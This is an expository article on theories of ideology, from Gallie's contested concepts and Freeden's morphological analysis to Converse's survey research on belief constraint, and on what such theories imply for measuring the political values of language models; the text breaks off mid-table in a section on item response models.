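# Theories of ideology and the measurement of values in language models

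## What is an ideology, and what is measured when a model's values are measured?

Most political scientists use "ideology" to mean a shared system of ideas about how a society works and how its members ought to arrange it, such as liberalism, socialism or conservatism. Scholars have long looked for ideologies in pamphlets, party programmes, parliamentary votes and opinion surveys. More recently, they and computer scientists have begun to look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because so many people now ask these programs political questions. A common method is to give a model a list of political statements, record whether it agrees with each, and use the answers to place it on a left-right scale. It is not obvious that this method measures the model's values, and the same difficulty arises when measuring people's values.

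People can support a basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to every citizen regardless of income or work, for different reasons. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski argued for it in the lead essay of a 2014 debate, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, because he wanted the state to stop supervising the poor. He objected to the forms, drug tests and home inspections that officials use to sort the deserving poor from the undeserving. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Two redistributive proposals*, presented basic income as a cornerstone of a more egalitarian capitalism. In Britain, according to a University of Bath blog, the libertarian Adam Smith Institute and the left-leaning group Compass both back basic income proposals.

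Both supporters would tick "agree" beside the statement that the state should pay everyone a basic income. That answer is enough for counting votes on a basic income bill, but it is a poor guide to what either of them would support next, because it doesn't show which values led them to it. Zwolinski wrote that no libertarian would want a basic income added to the existing welfare state, and he discussed a plan by the writer Charles Murray to replace every programme that benefits only some citizens with a payment of $10,000 a year to each adult over 21. Someone whose aim is equality has no such reason to give up housing assistance or food stamps.

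Asking for the reasons behind a view helps only to a degree, because people with different ideologies can give the same reason. Stanford's table *Supporting UBI from the Perspective of Different Frameworks of Justice, by Theme* sets out the case for a universal basic income under six political philosophies and 13 themes. Only right libertarians appear under the efficiency of welfare, and only feminists under the recognition of care work. But five of the six schools welcome an end to means-testing, the practice of checking applicants' incomes before paying them. Libertarians dislike its paternalism, republicans (in the philosophical sense, people who understand freedom as the absence of domination) want to reduce the bureaucracy's power over claimants, and socialists hope for more equal relations of power. Two people could therefore both give "freedom" as their reason and mean different things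 by it. Each would be treating one meaning of a disputed concept as settled, which scholars of ideology call decontestation.

### Values, beliefs, positions and ideologies

People conflate several of these notions in everyday speech. *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (Joseph, Williams and Lazer, 2026) separates them in a way that suits the basic income case well.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
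|---|---|---|
| Value | An abstract ideal that guides conduct | Freedom from supervision; equality |
| Attitude | A tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably | Being in favour of a basic income |
| Belief | A judgement that a statement is true | Means tests discourage people from taking work |
| Rationalization | A reason that justifies a belief | Claimants lose benefits as their earnings rise |
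| Position | A preference that someone states | "I support a basic income" |

Joseph and colleagues treat values, attitudes, beliefs and rationalizations as the material of ideologies, but exclude positions, which they call expressed issue stances. Stating a position is behaviour, and the audience, the wording of the question and the speaker's loyalties all affect what is stated, even in surveys. Joseph and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that survey respondents put an answer together from whatever considerations come to mind rather than looking up a stored opinion.

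Other scholars define these terms differently. Some count values and attitudes as kinds of belief. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, link stance more closely to ideology, defining it as an ideological position towards a target, such as a politician or a border policy. They still distinguish the two because an ideology is stable and covers many topics, while a stance concerns one target and varies from person to person. On either account, a single answer is far too little to count as an ideology.

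Scholars have long disagreed about what else an ideology requires. The article *Ideology*, which proposes a typology of the concept, counts more than 30 attributes that scholars frequently attach to the word. The political scientist John Gerring surveyed the definitions in 1997, and Joseph and colleagues take from him the one feature that nearly all definitions include, which he called coherence. It means that a group of people believe the concepts in the collection belong together.

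The disagreement partly follows disciplinary borders. Leader Maynard's *A Map of the Field of Ideological Analysis* divides the research into three families. Conceptual approaches study the content of systems of ideas, often through the writings of particular thinkers and movements. Discursive approaches study the speech and writing through which people spread ideologies, and they tend to use the word "ideology" critically, for ideas that help sustain domination. Quantitative approaches, which are strongest in the United States, apply statistics to surveys and votes, and many researchers who use them take "ideology" to mean little more than a position on a line between liberal and conservative. Audits of language models have mostly developed from the quantitative approaches and share their limited account of how ideas fit together.

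The definitions commonly treat ideology as social, which fits language models awkwardly. Groups hold ideologies, usually in opposition to other groups, and Joseph and colleagues do not count a belief that everybody shares as ideological. A single person expresses only a sample of what the group thinks. A single model would also express only a sample, and its answers might contain pieces of several ideologies that no human group has held together as a whole.

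### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Between input and output, the model computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. These change with the text, while the weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

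Training has two broad stages. In the first, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues put American policy questions to the base version of a model called Mistral Nemo. It answered "Support" to every item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when they reversed the order, so its answers reflected the order of the options and not the policies.

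In the second stage, tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and then often reward it for the kinds of answers human raters prefer. Chatbots run on tuned models. Either stage can affect a model's political answers, because the first-stage training text reflects its writers' political views, and developers and raters have their own ideas of what makes a good reply to a political question.

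The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. Developers usually put their own instructions before the user's question, and a researcher may add a role for the model to play or a list of permitted replies.

The way the software picks each token matters too. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of that token is

exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

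where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software takes the top one every time. A second setting, top-p, confines the choice to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "Support" a probability of 55% and "Oppose" 45%. Over a hundred runs it will support the policy about 55 times; at temperature zero it will do so a hundred times. Aldahoul and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to zero and found almost perfect agreement between repeated runs. That makes their results easy to reproduce, but it cannot reveal whether a model leans towards an answer strongly or by a hair.

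Researchers look for a model's values in its questionnaire answers, its free text and its activations. They score its responses to fixed statements, often against the answers of human respondents. They study its essays or conversations for the reasons it gives and the meanings it attaches to political words. They also search its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for patterns that track some property, such as the party a text favours.

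Free text comes closest to what the basic income example requires, but it is easy to misread. Joseph and colleagues used a language model to label tweets about race with the beliefs they expressed. One tweet read "Race is not real. Anti-Black racism is real." Its author was a prominent advocate of intersectionality, a body of thought that traces inequality to structural conditions. The model labelled the tweet, with high confidence, as expressing the belief that race is a superficial trait with no bearing on a person's worth, which belongs to the rival, colour-blind ideology. A statistical model that included the author's other tweets estimated a near-zero probability that the author held that belief.

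### Ideology as a pattern of behaviour

Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean the pattern in a model's answers to political and normative questions. They argue that this pattern is fairly stable when researchers question a model repeatedly, and that it can be located in the same spaces that political scientists use for human politicians. They make no claim about beliefs or mental states behind the pattern, so a model can have an ideology in this sense whether or not it has any. Political scientists treat legislators in much the same way, working from roll-call votes because they can't observe convictions.

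Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with senators has limits. People feel discomfort when their views conflict, belong to parties and communities, and lose face when others catch them in a contradiction. These pressures push a person's opinions towards some consistency. A model faces none of them, so any consistency among its positions is a by-product of its training text and tuning. A voter and a model might be equally consistent for unrelated reasons, and a pattern that lets an analyst guess a voter's next answer may fail for a model where it would hold for any voter.

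Models also depend far more on context. Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives voting on a bill, a Supreme Court judge deciding a case, or a voter answering a survey. In their account, a model has "a family of conditional response distributions", one for each combination of role, instructions and settings, rather than a single underlying ideology. The object of study is *P*(answer | question, role, instructions, settings), and a score that omits the conditions is incomplete. The role can matter a good deal. For example, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative of the models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter.

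Answers are more consistent within one role. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the voter prompt or removed the role altogether, the new answers agreed with the old ones at an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They read this as evidence that the exact wording hardly matters. But for a model that splits its answers evenly between support and opposition, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of them changed, or some 14 of the 92 questions. An overall score can stay much the same despite that many changes, but a conclusion about a single issue may not hold.

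A clear advantage of the behavioural definition is that researchers can apply it without first deciding whether a machine can believe anything. The term *value orientation* likewise refers to the pattern of values and political positions that a model expresses, with no claim about inner conviction. But the result depends heavily on which behaviour is included in the pattern. If only votes and ticked boxes count, two models that endorse a basic income for opposite reasons are classed as alike. The definition also allows researchers to include the reasons a model offers and how it uses a word like "freedom" from one answer to the next, since both are behaviour.

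### The trouble with "bias"

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias", which is common in the literature on models and politics. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the true value, so it can only be defined where there is a true value. Most authors use "political bias" to mean a departure from neutrality. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that because nobody has a satisfactory definition of political neutrality, nobody can have one of political bias either. Daffara and colleagues raise a similar doubt about software that classifies texts as biased or unbiased, because this task arguably assumes that neutral, factual texts exist.

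A neutral position is hard to identify on a question such as basic income. It might be the midpoint between two parties, the median voter's opinion, current policy, or a refusal to answer. These can all differ, and most vary by country and year. A refusal also has effects if a model declines to discuss basic income but readily explains the merits of the existing welfare system.

The word is easier to defend when it means unequal treatment. Some researchers have asked models for limericks about politicians of different parties and compared the warmth of the verses. This comparison does not require a neutral limerick as a baseline, but it assumes that the politicians deserve equal warmth, and that assumption needs an argument.

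Researchers also find it hard to avoid relying on an idea of neutrality. In a later part of their study, Aldahoul and colleagues had three language models classify replies to real political questions as conservative, liberal or neutral. The models agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38, which is roughly what one would expect if the categories had no clear boundaries. The study's survey comparisons are easier to defend. A claim that a model's answers to 46 policy questions place it to the left of the average American voter depends on a list of questions, a sample of voters and a scoring rule, and a researcher can publish all three.

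## How do concepts make up an ideology?

Supporters of a basic income can all appeal to freedom while disagreeing about what freedom is, and a dictionary can't settle which of them is right. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) contrasted two arguments about a painting. People arguing over whether it is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. But if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may know every fact about it and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what art is.

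Gallie called concepts like art essentially contested, because using them properly "inevitably involves endless disputes". His other examples were democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and later writers usually add liberty.

Gallie imagined a sport to show how a dispute can be endless without being foolish. Teams bowl at objects, as in skittles, and each team specializes in a different style, such as speed, direction, swerve or spin. Nobody keeps score and there are no judges. The team that plays best is the champion, and every team's supporters believe that theirs plays best. A fine display of fast bowling may win over someone who was already wavering, and may unsettle committed supporters of other teams without converting them. Gallie concluded that arguments over a contested concept can have rational force even though none will ever end the dispute.

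Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must (1) credit someone with a valued achievement. That achievement must be (2) internally complex, so that people can (3) describe its worth differently by ranking its parts differently. It must also be (4) open to revision in circumstances that nobody can foresee. Finally, people must (5) use the concept against rival uses, knowing that others reject their own. These conditions might all hold when people are merely using one word for two unrelated things, so Gallie added two more. All the users must (6) trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, as many political movements claim descent from the French Revolution. It must also be plausible that (7) competition between the users sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

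Democracy fits Gallie's account of an essentially contested concept fairly well. Some people put the majority's power to remove a government first, others the equal right of all citizens to reach high office, and others continuous participation in political life. Two observers who rank these differently can agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether it is democratic, so a questionnaire item on the subject has no single correct answer. Gallie found only two popular accounts of social justice. In one, people receive what they merit, and in the other, they cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them among all who cooperate. He labelled these liberal and socialist, but thought that any morality worth the name contains both.

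### From single concepts to a configuration

People argue endlessly about what justice means, but a government that passes a law in the name of justice has to act on one meaning. The political theorist Michael Freeden calls settling on one meaning "decontestation" and regards it as a main function of ideologies. For example, a liberal decontests liberty when she says that it simply *is* the freedom to develop one's abilities, though her opponents will go on using other meanings.

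Freeden set out his method, morphological analysis, in the 1996 book *Ideologies and Political Theory*. *Demokratiebegriffe als „Superkonzepte“* (Gsänger 2019), which extends the method to concepts of democracy, explains that Freeden started from Gallie's account of contested concepts but dropped much of it. Freeden allows that people use contested concepts to condemn as well as to praise. He also points out that the concepts describe facts, since something has to happen to a person before anyone can call that person self-determining. He rejects Gallie's exemplar because a universally accepted original would amount to a correct version from which everyone else had strayed. He sees no reason to expect argument to improve a concept, since people may lose or abandon parts of its meaning along the way.

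Freeden begins his analysis with the components of a single concept. He argues that every known use of "liberty" includes the idea of not being constrained. He calls this component ineliminable because somebody who used the word without it would be talking about something else. But the component has little content on its own, since it leaves open who should be free (individuals, groups or states), what they should be free from (physical force, inner obstacles or impersonal outside forces) and what their freedom would consist in.

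People fill these gaps with neighbouring concepts. Some neighbours are logically connected to the original concept. Non-constraint, for example, has to take some specific form, such as autonomy, self-determination or self-development. No one can adopt every possibility, so culture, meaning the practices, institutions and ethical codes of a time and place, narrows the choice. Culture can also override logic. Women could not vote in Swiss national elections until 1971, yet people there believed they had universal suffrage and therefore political equality.

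An ideology's core concepts are the ones it cannot do without, as liberalism cannot do without liberty. Adjacent concepts make the core's meaning more specific, and the core partly shapes their meaning in turn. According to Gsänger, Freeden's example is the Western tradition, in which liberty comes to mean self-determination when paired with democracy, and democracy comes to mean *limited* popular government when paired with liberty. Peripheral concepts tie the ideology to particular times and policies. Some of them, which Freeden calls the margin, matter little to the core. Others, the perimeter, are mostly policy proposals that apply the ideology's general ideas to events such as a financial crisis or mass migration.

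Freeden describes the arrangement by four properties:

- **Proximity:** which concepts stand close enough together to affect each other's meaning.
- **Priority:** how concepts rank, from core to periphery.
- **Proportionality:** how much space each concept or theme receives compared with the rest.
- **Permeability:** how far ideologies overlap, since their adherents share and borrow concepts.

In *Rooms with shifting views*, a 1998 review in Times Higher Education, the political theorist Robert Eccleshall described one of Freeden's favourite comparisons, of an ideology to a furnished room. A bedroom needs somewhere to sleep, but a bed surrounded by works of theology suggests something different from a bed surrounded by erotic gadgets. If the owner sleeps in an armchair and puts a cooker where the bed was, it is no longer clear what to call the room.

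### Liberty in four ideologies

In a hypothetical country that has long taxed large inheritances, parliament is considering three proposals: to raise the tax and spend the money on free adult education, to close fee-paying schools, and to abolish the tax immediately. A liberal, a libertarian, a socialist and a conservative all say they want people to be free.

In *Political Philosophy and Ideology* (2018), Freeden places liberty beside individuality and human development in the liberalism that descends from John Stuart Mill. In this sense of liberty, a person who never learned to read is constrained even if nobody coerces them, and the state may help. The English liberal J. A. Hobson applied this idea broadly in 1909. He thought that no one was free for the full purposes of civilised life without free land, travel, energy and credit, as well as security, justice and education (quoted in Freeden's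 *Ideology: Picking up the pieces?*, 2023). A liberal of this kind would raise the inheritance tax to pay for adult education, but she would probably leave fee-paying schools open because she values variety in how people live and bring up their children.

Freeden says that placing liberty beside unlimited accumulation of property produces an outline "noticeably remote" from this one. The constraint that matters most is now interference with what people own and with the contracts they choose to make. An inheritance tax interferes with ownership whatever the state does with the money, so the libertarian would abolish it and leave the schools alone. Libertarians are not concerned only with the owners of large estates. Zwolinski, for example, wanted a basic income in place of drug tests and home inspections, though his remedy, too, was for officials to interfere less.

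Socialists place equality at the core, along with sociability, well-being and labour. Combined with these concepts, liberty includes freedom from dependence on people who own more. On this view, a worker who must take the only job on offer is unfree even if no law stops her from refusing it. The socialist would raise the tax for much the same purpose as the liberal, and would also close the fee-paying schools, because they allow wealthy parents to buy advantages that other children lack.

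Conservatism is the hardest of the four ideologies to fit into this account. Freeden regards the proper management of change as its central concern. A conservative who shares that concern will tend to understand liberty as a set of liberties that people enjoy under inherited institutions and that depend on order. *Still the Stranger at the Feast?*, an article on ideology in twentieth-century British politics, adds that conservatives acquire the content of their concepts largely by reacting to their opponents. They have both defended and deplored the state, and celebrated and challenged free enterprise. The conservative in this parliament would oppose the higher tax and the school closures as upheavals. He might well also hesitate to abolish overnight a tax on which the public finances have long relied.

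| | Liberal | Libertarian | Socialist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty's neighbours | Individuality, human development | Property | Equality, well-being, labour | Order, inherited institutions |
| What counts as a constraint | Ignorance and poverty as well as coercion | Interference with ownership and contract | Dependence on those who own more | Upheaval and those who impose it |
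| Raise the tax for adult education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Close fee-paying schools | No | No | Yes | No |
| Abolish the tax at once | No | Yes | No | No |

Real liberals and conservatives are more varied than these. Freeden notes that liberals have diverged for over a century depending on whether they gave more weight to markets or to welfare. A liberal who put markets first might answer all three questions as the libertarian does.

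### What the theory predicts for measurement

If a researcher asks only about raising the tax, the liberal and the socialist give one answer and the libertarian and the conservative give the other. As with basic income, different configurations can lead to the same position. Asking all three questions does produce a distinct pattern of answers for each person, but only because whoever chose the questions already knew where the ideologies disagree. A list written without that knowledge could contain fifty items on which the liberal and the socialist agree.

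Adding up the answers would lose information. If support for the higher tax, support for closing the schools and opposition to abolishing the tax each count as one left-wing point, the socialist scores three, the liberal two, the conservative one and the libertarian zero. The socialist and the liberal are then one point apart, as are the conservative and the libertarian, but the first two disagree about equality and the other two about how fast to change an institution. Even if the answers predicted one another well, a property that the political scientist Philip Converse called constraint, that alone would not show which concepts produced the pattern.

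In Britain, Labour and the Conservatives both adopted some of John Maynard Keynes's economic policies, although many of his ideas clashed with beliefs in both parties. *Still the Stranger at the Feast?* attributes this to the parties' shared hostility to classical liberal economics and their shared commitment to full employment. Researchers therefore shouldn't dismiss agreement between rivals as coincidence. The rivals may share some concepts and not others, and researchers have to find out which.

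The theory also predicts that one term can express different concepts. In Freeden's 2023 article, former socialists adopt "equality of opportunity" to acknowledge individual choice, liberals adopt it to demand that people be compensated for social and economic disadvantages, and some conservatives endorse it only in words. Counting how often the phrase appears would group all these uses together.

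People can use a concept without its usual label. In *The Future of Socialism*, the Labour thinker Anthony Crosland, who believed in social equality, described society as an organic unity that a violent shock might damage throughout. This is a familiar conservative idea, but a search of his book for conservative vocabulary might miss it, and its presence does not make him a conservative.

*On Concepts as Historical Forms* (De Bolla, 2025) takes the difference between words and concepts as an axiom and uses a measure of word association to trace concepts through eighteenth-century books. Such a measure can detect proximity. If "liberty" is associated with "property" in one set of texts and with "education" in another, that is some evidence of two configurations. The measure gives weaker evidence of priority, because a writer may discuss efficiency on every page but give it up as soon as it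 conflicts with fairness, which she hardly mentions. In Freeden's terms, efficiency takes up more space (proportionality) but fairness ranks higher (priority), and only a conflict between them shows the ranking. Asghari and Biały have since looked for contested meanings in text written by language models.

An ideology's policy proposals lie at its edge and can change without its core concepts changing. Adherents revise these proposals in response to events, and when a policy fails, they have a lot of room to decide which of their ideas to revise. Gsänger compares this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's picture of knowledge as a web of beliefs that meets experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, the conflict doesn't determine which beliefs to adjust. If a new version of a chatbot stops supporting the inheritance tax, it may be giving more weight to evidence that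 the tax raises little money, or it may be treating property differently. Asking about another wealth tax that raises a lot of money would help to separate these explanations.

An ideology can also keep its name while its core changes. In Freeden's account, British liberals played down the older belief that people flourish only through mutual dependence and returned to a more individualist creed. A questionnaire made up of policy items mostly samples the perimeter, so it may record large changes while the core is steady, or miss a change in the core that has not yet affected policy.

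### Finding the core

An analyst looking for the core of an ideology can easily reason in a circle, for example by choosing liberals for their devotion to liberty, reading what they wrote, and reporting that liberty is the core of liberalism. Freeden relies on usage to avoid this. In Gsänger's summary, an ineliminable component of a concept is present in every known use of the concept but is not logically necessary to it, so one intelligible counterexample would refute the claim that a component is ineliminable.

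Identifying a core by looking for shared features works tolerably well for single concepts. It is harder for ideologies. To find the core of liberalism, for example, an analyst must first decide which texts are liberal, and party names are an unreliable guide. Freeden notes that parties with "Liberal" in their names hold many conservative tenets in Japan and Australia. The analyst can at least select texts by one criterion, such as membership of a movement, and check the proposed core against a second set selected by a different one.

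Another way to test whether a concept is core to an ideology is to imagine the ideology without it. Some historians treat inequality as the core of conservatism. *Still the Stranger at the Feast?* objects that conservatives distrust universal principles and endorse inequality only as far as experience seems to recommend it, so in theory they could do without it. If that is right, a concept can be very common in an ideology's texts without belonging to its core. But the objection leaves conservatism with a core that consists of an attitude to change and no substantive value. Such a core is compatible with so many positions that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

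Two competent analysts may also map the same ideology differently. Eccleshall thought Freeden's research strategy "by far the best available" for mapping ideologies, but he placed equality nearer to the centre of liberalism than Freeden did. Freeden began with Mill, whereas Eccleshall preferred to start with earlier republicans who opposed aristocracy and demanded a roughly even distribution of property. Eccleshall also doubted that authority and inequality were merely adjacent concepts in conservatism. They disagreed about liberalism because they chose different texts, but their disagreement about conservatism seems to be about how much weight to give the same material.

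This would not embarrass Freeden, who regards the study of ideologies as interpretation throughout and argues in the 2023 article that every presentation of facts involves choosing and ranking them. He still judges some interpretations better than others, by criteria such as complexity, critical distance and relevance. This is a reasonable defence for a scholar who has spent decades with the texts, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to compare twenty language models, because the method has no coding rules that would let two readers work separately and then calculate how often they agreed. Someone would have to write those rules, and the disagreement over conservatism suggests that priority would be the hardest property to code.

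### Ordinary and fragmented thought

Much of the work on ideologies relies on books by major thinkers, but most people don't write books. Freeden acknowledges this limitation in the 2023 article, saying that Mill produced the best and most profound version of liberal philosophy but is largely unrepresentative of nineteenth-century liberalism, with its many currents and contradictions. Caciuleanu (2020), in *Ideologies as theoretical models*, argues that morphological analysis overlooks grassroots movements and the initial decontestation, when people first settle what a contested word means. He proposes treating ideologies as personal theoretical models, so that analysts could begin studying a movement before it has any canonical texts.

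Freeden now describes ideologies as being "in pieces", because people express political ideas in tweets and slogans, ideas change faster, and fragments move easily from one ideology to another. He wonders how many tweets it takes to make an ideology. An ideology's core concepts used to change more slowly than the concepts around them, but he thinks they can no longer hold the rest in place. Socialists, for instance, have moved from material equality towards equality of opportunity, partly to win elections. The University of Oxford's *The coming realignment of ideology studies* reports a similar shift among scholars, who submit fewer articles on the traditional ideologies to the *Journal of Political Ideologies*.

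He still wants scholars to study morphology, but with less focus on chains of concepts and more attention to patterns of everyday speech. He also wants them to take frequent samples as concepts regroup and to notice what people leave unsaid. But he calls statistical aggregation inappropriate for interpreting political ideas. This leaves a gap in his argument, because whether cores have weakened, and for how many people, is partly a question of frequency, which close reading of selected examples can't answer.

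Other scholars continue to treat the method as central. Ostrowski's editorial *The apotheosis of conceptual morphology* took up the first 31 pages of the 2025 volume of the *Journal of Political Ideologies*. Researchers have also applied the method to looser bodies of thought than liberalism or socialism. *Civilizationism in the European Union beyond the far right* treats the idea that Europe is a civilisation as a "thin" ideology, one that supports larger arrangements of concepts. The study finds this ideology among liberals as well as on the far right. The liberal version emerged during the refugee crisis of 2014–2019 and consolidated during the Ukraine crisis of 2022–2023. So the method can work for incomplete ideas that more than one political camp holds, at least when the analyst follows them across a large public debate.

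This kind of analysis is harder to apply to a single speaker who has said only a few things. If people combine pieces of several ideologies, an analyst cannot assume that any one person's views have a core. The same caution applies to a language model. Unlike the author of a single tweet, however, a model will answer as many further questions about liberty as a researcher asks.

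## How do political scientists measure whether beliefs form a system?

Freeden's method needs texts, and most voters never write any. Political scientists who study ordinary voters therefore use surveys to measure how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, which is a narrower question than Freeden's.

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the term "constraint" for how well some of a person's opinions predict the others. In 1950s America, an analyst who knew that someone opposed expanding Social Security would guess that the same person opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. The more often such guesses succeed, the stronger the constraint. Converse also described a dynamic form, in which changing one opinion puts pressure on a person to change another. Suppose a voter's party switches sides on a policy she cares about.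 She can turn against the party or change her mind about the policy, and Converse defined the opinion she keeps as the more central one in her belief system.

Little of this constraint comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want higher public spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, but few political opinions exclude one another so strictly, and people may never think about their contradictory opinions together. In Converse's data, Americans who favoured more welfare services were also more insistent on tax cuts. Converse argued that most constraint is social. A few people work out which positions belong together, and others receive those positions as a package, learning which ones go together more easily than they learn why. The contents of a package can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, dressed plainly, shared their property and withdrew from worldly affairs,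 but they also prized machinery and invented an early washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected the Shakers to shun machinery.

### How many people think ideologically?

Converse used interviews from 1956 in which a national sample of Americans discussed the parties and candidates in their own words. He sorted the respondents into five levels.

| Level | Basis for judging parties and candidates | Whole sample | Voters |
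|---|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | An abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal versus conservative | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Near-ideologue | Such a yardstick, but with little reliance on it or doubtful understanding | 9% | 12% |
| Group interest | How a party would treat groups such as farmers or workers | 42% | 45% |
| Nature of the times | War, peace, prosperity or depression, or one narrow policy | 24% | 22% |
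| No issue content | Party loyalty or personal qualities, without any policy | 22.5% | 17.5% |

When interviewers went back to the same people in 1960 and asked what "conservative" and "liberal" meant, 17% gave a broad explanation and 37% could give none. Many of the rest thought the difference was simply that one party spent money and the other saved it.

People who can't explain their views in abstract terms might still have well-organized opinions. To check, Converse compared the answers of candidates for Congress in 1958 with those of the public, using a measure of association on which 0 means no relationship and 1 the strongest possible. The measure averaged 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public between pairs of domestic issues, 0.25 and 0.11 between domestic and foreign issues, and 0.39 and 0.11 between issues and party preference. One respondent called himself a strong socialist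 because socialists stood up for the working man and he was a working man, but he also felt strongly that the government should leave housing and electric power to private business.

The candidates' higher figures don't necessarily mean that they had reasoned their way to a system. Coppock and Green (2022) found dynamic constraint lacking even among elected officials and party activists. Their experiment suggested one reason these elites' opinions still line up, which is that other people may be more likely to chide them for inconsistency.

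### Why do people change their answers?

Converse's colleagues asked the same people the same questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Converse had no such interviews with politicians, but he estimated from roll-call votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

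People's first answers also predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, predictions should have been worse over four years than over two. Converse inferred that some people had fixed opinions and nearly everyone else was answering at random. Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes. If a share *s* of the population has a fixed opinion on a two-sided question and everyone else answers at random, the share who repeat their answer is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this to 65% gives *s* = 30%, which would leave seven people in ten without an opinion on a typical issue.

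This model almost perfectly fitted responses to the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and power. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he supposed that a small number of people had genuinely changed their minds about them.

The same numbers have a less pessimistic explanation. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 23% of the time, perhaps because the question is vague. A person's answers in two surveys match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of the time, whether the surveys are two or four years apart.

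Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued that much of the instability is measurement error of this kind and that averaging several questions on a subject removes most of it. If a share *ρ* of the variation in answers to one question reflects real opinion and the rest is independent error, the share for an average of *k* such questions is

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

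If *ρ* = 0.3 for each question, the average of ten questions has a reliability of 0.81. When researchers average questions this way, they find that stable opinions are common, at least within broad areas of policy. Measurement error also makes constraint look weaker than it is. If two opinions have a true correlation of 0.6 and *ρ* is 0.4 for each question, the observed correlation is only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging ten questions on each subject would raise it to about 0.52. Some of the gap in constraint between Converse's candidates and his public may therefore come from a difference in measurement error.

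Averaging can also make vague leanings look like opinions. A voter might have no view on any particular economic proposal but some sympathy for the left, so that she picks the left-wing answer 70% of the time, deciding afresh at every interview. She would repeat her answer to a given question only 58% of the time. Over 20 questions, though, she would give about 14 left-wing answers at each interview, so her average would look fairly steady. Converse could be right that she has no opinions on the particular proposals, and his critics could still be right that she has a stable leaning.

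Converse considered whether the questions were bad. He picked out people whose free comments showed an interest in some controversy, and their answers to the fixed questions about it were much more stable, approaching the stability of party loyalties. Vague questions should have confused these people too, so the amount of error seems to depend on who is answering as well as on the wording. A more recent study, *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, estimates that on average 76% of the variation in answers to its issue questions is valid and 23% is random error, which is much better than Converse's figures would suggest. Other questions, asked of less interested people, could produce far more error.

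John Zaller's account of survey answers makes it harder to separate real opinions from non-attitudes. According to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015), Zaller described his book as "essentially a synthesis and extension" of two of Converse's early papers. He thought that people draw on considerations that often conflict, so their answers depend on which ones come to mind. Suppose 70% of a man's considerations favour admitting more immigrants, and he answers with the majority of three that come to mind independently each time he is asked. He will favour admission 78% of the time, and will take the same side in two interviews about 66% of the time. This is again close to Converse's 13 in 20, though the man is neither guessing nor misreading the question.

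If Zaller is right, anything that brings a particular consideration to mind, such as an earlier question or a news story, should push the man's answer in a predictable direction. Random error would not produce this pattern. If his answers do shift this way, a researcher learns more about him by asking in several contexts than by trying to find the one wording that reveals what he really thinks.

### From a list of answers to a point on a line

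When researchers want a single number for each person, they usually estimate an ideal point, as they do for legislators from their votes. The standard tool is the two-parameter item response model, which comes from educational testing. It gives the probability that person *i* chooses the conservative answer to question *j* as

Pr(*y<sub>ij</sub>* = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *α<sub>j</sub>*))).

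Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the person's ideal point, with higher values more conservative. The cutpoint *α<sub>j</sub>* is the position at which a person is equally likely to give either answer. The discrimination *β<sub>j</sub>* measures how sharply the probability rises around the cutpoint, so a question with a *β<sub>j</sub>* near zero is almost useless for estimating anyone's ideal point. Software searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. It can infer which answers belong on the same side from the pattern of responses, so researchers don't have to decide this in advance.

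A centrist will give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the first two proposals below, a minimum wage of $20 and one of $5. Someone who wants to leave the minimum wage roughly where it is opposes both, giving one conservative answer and one liberal one. The last two proposals do the same for immigration. Suppose *β* = 2 for all four questions.

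| Proposal | Cutpoint | Centrist | Voter with offsetting views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage to $20 an hour | −1 | Oppose (conservative) | Support (liberal) |
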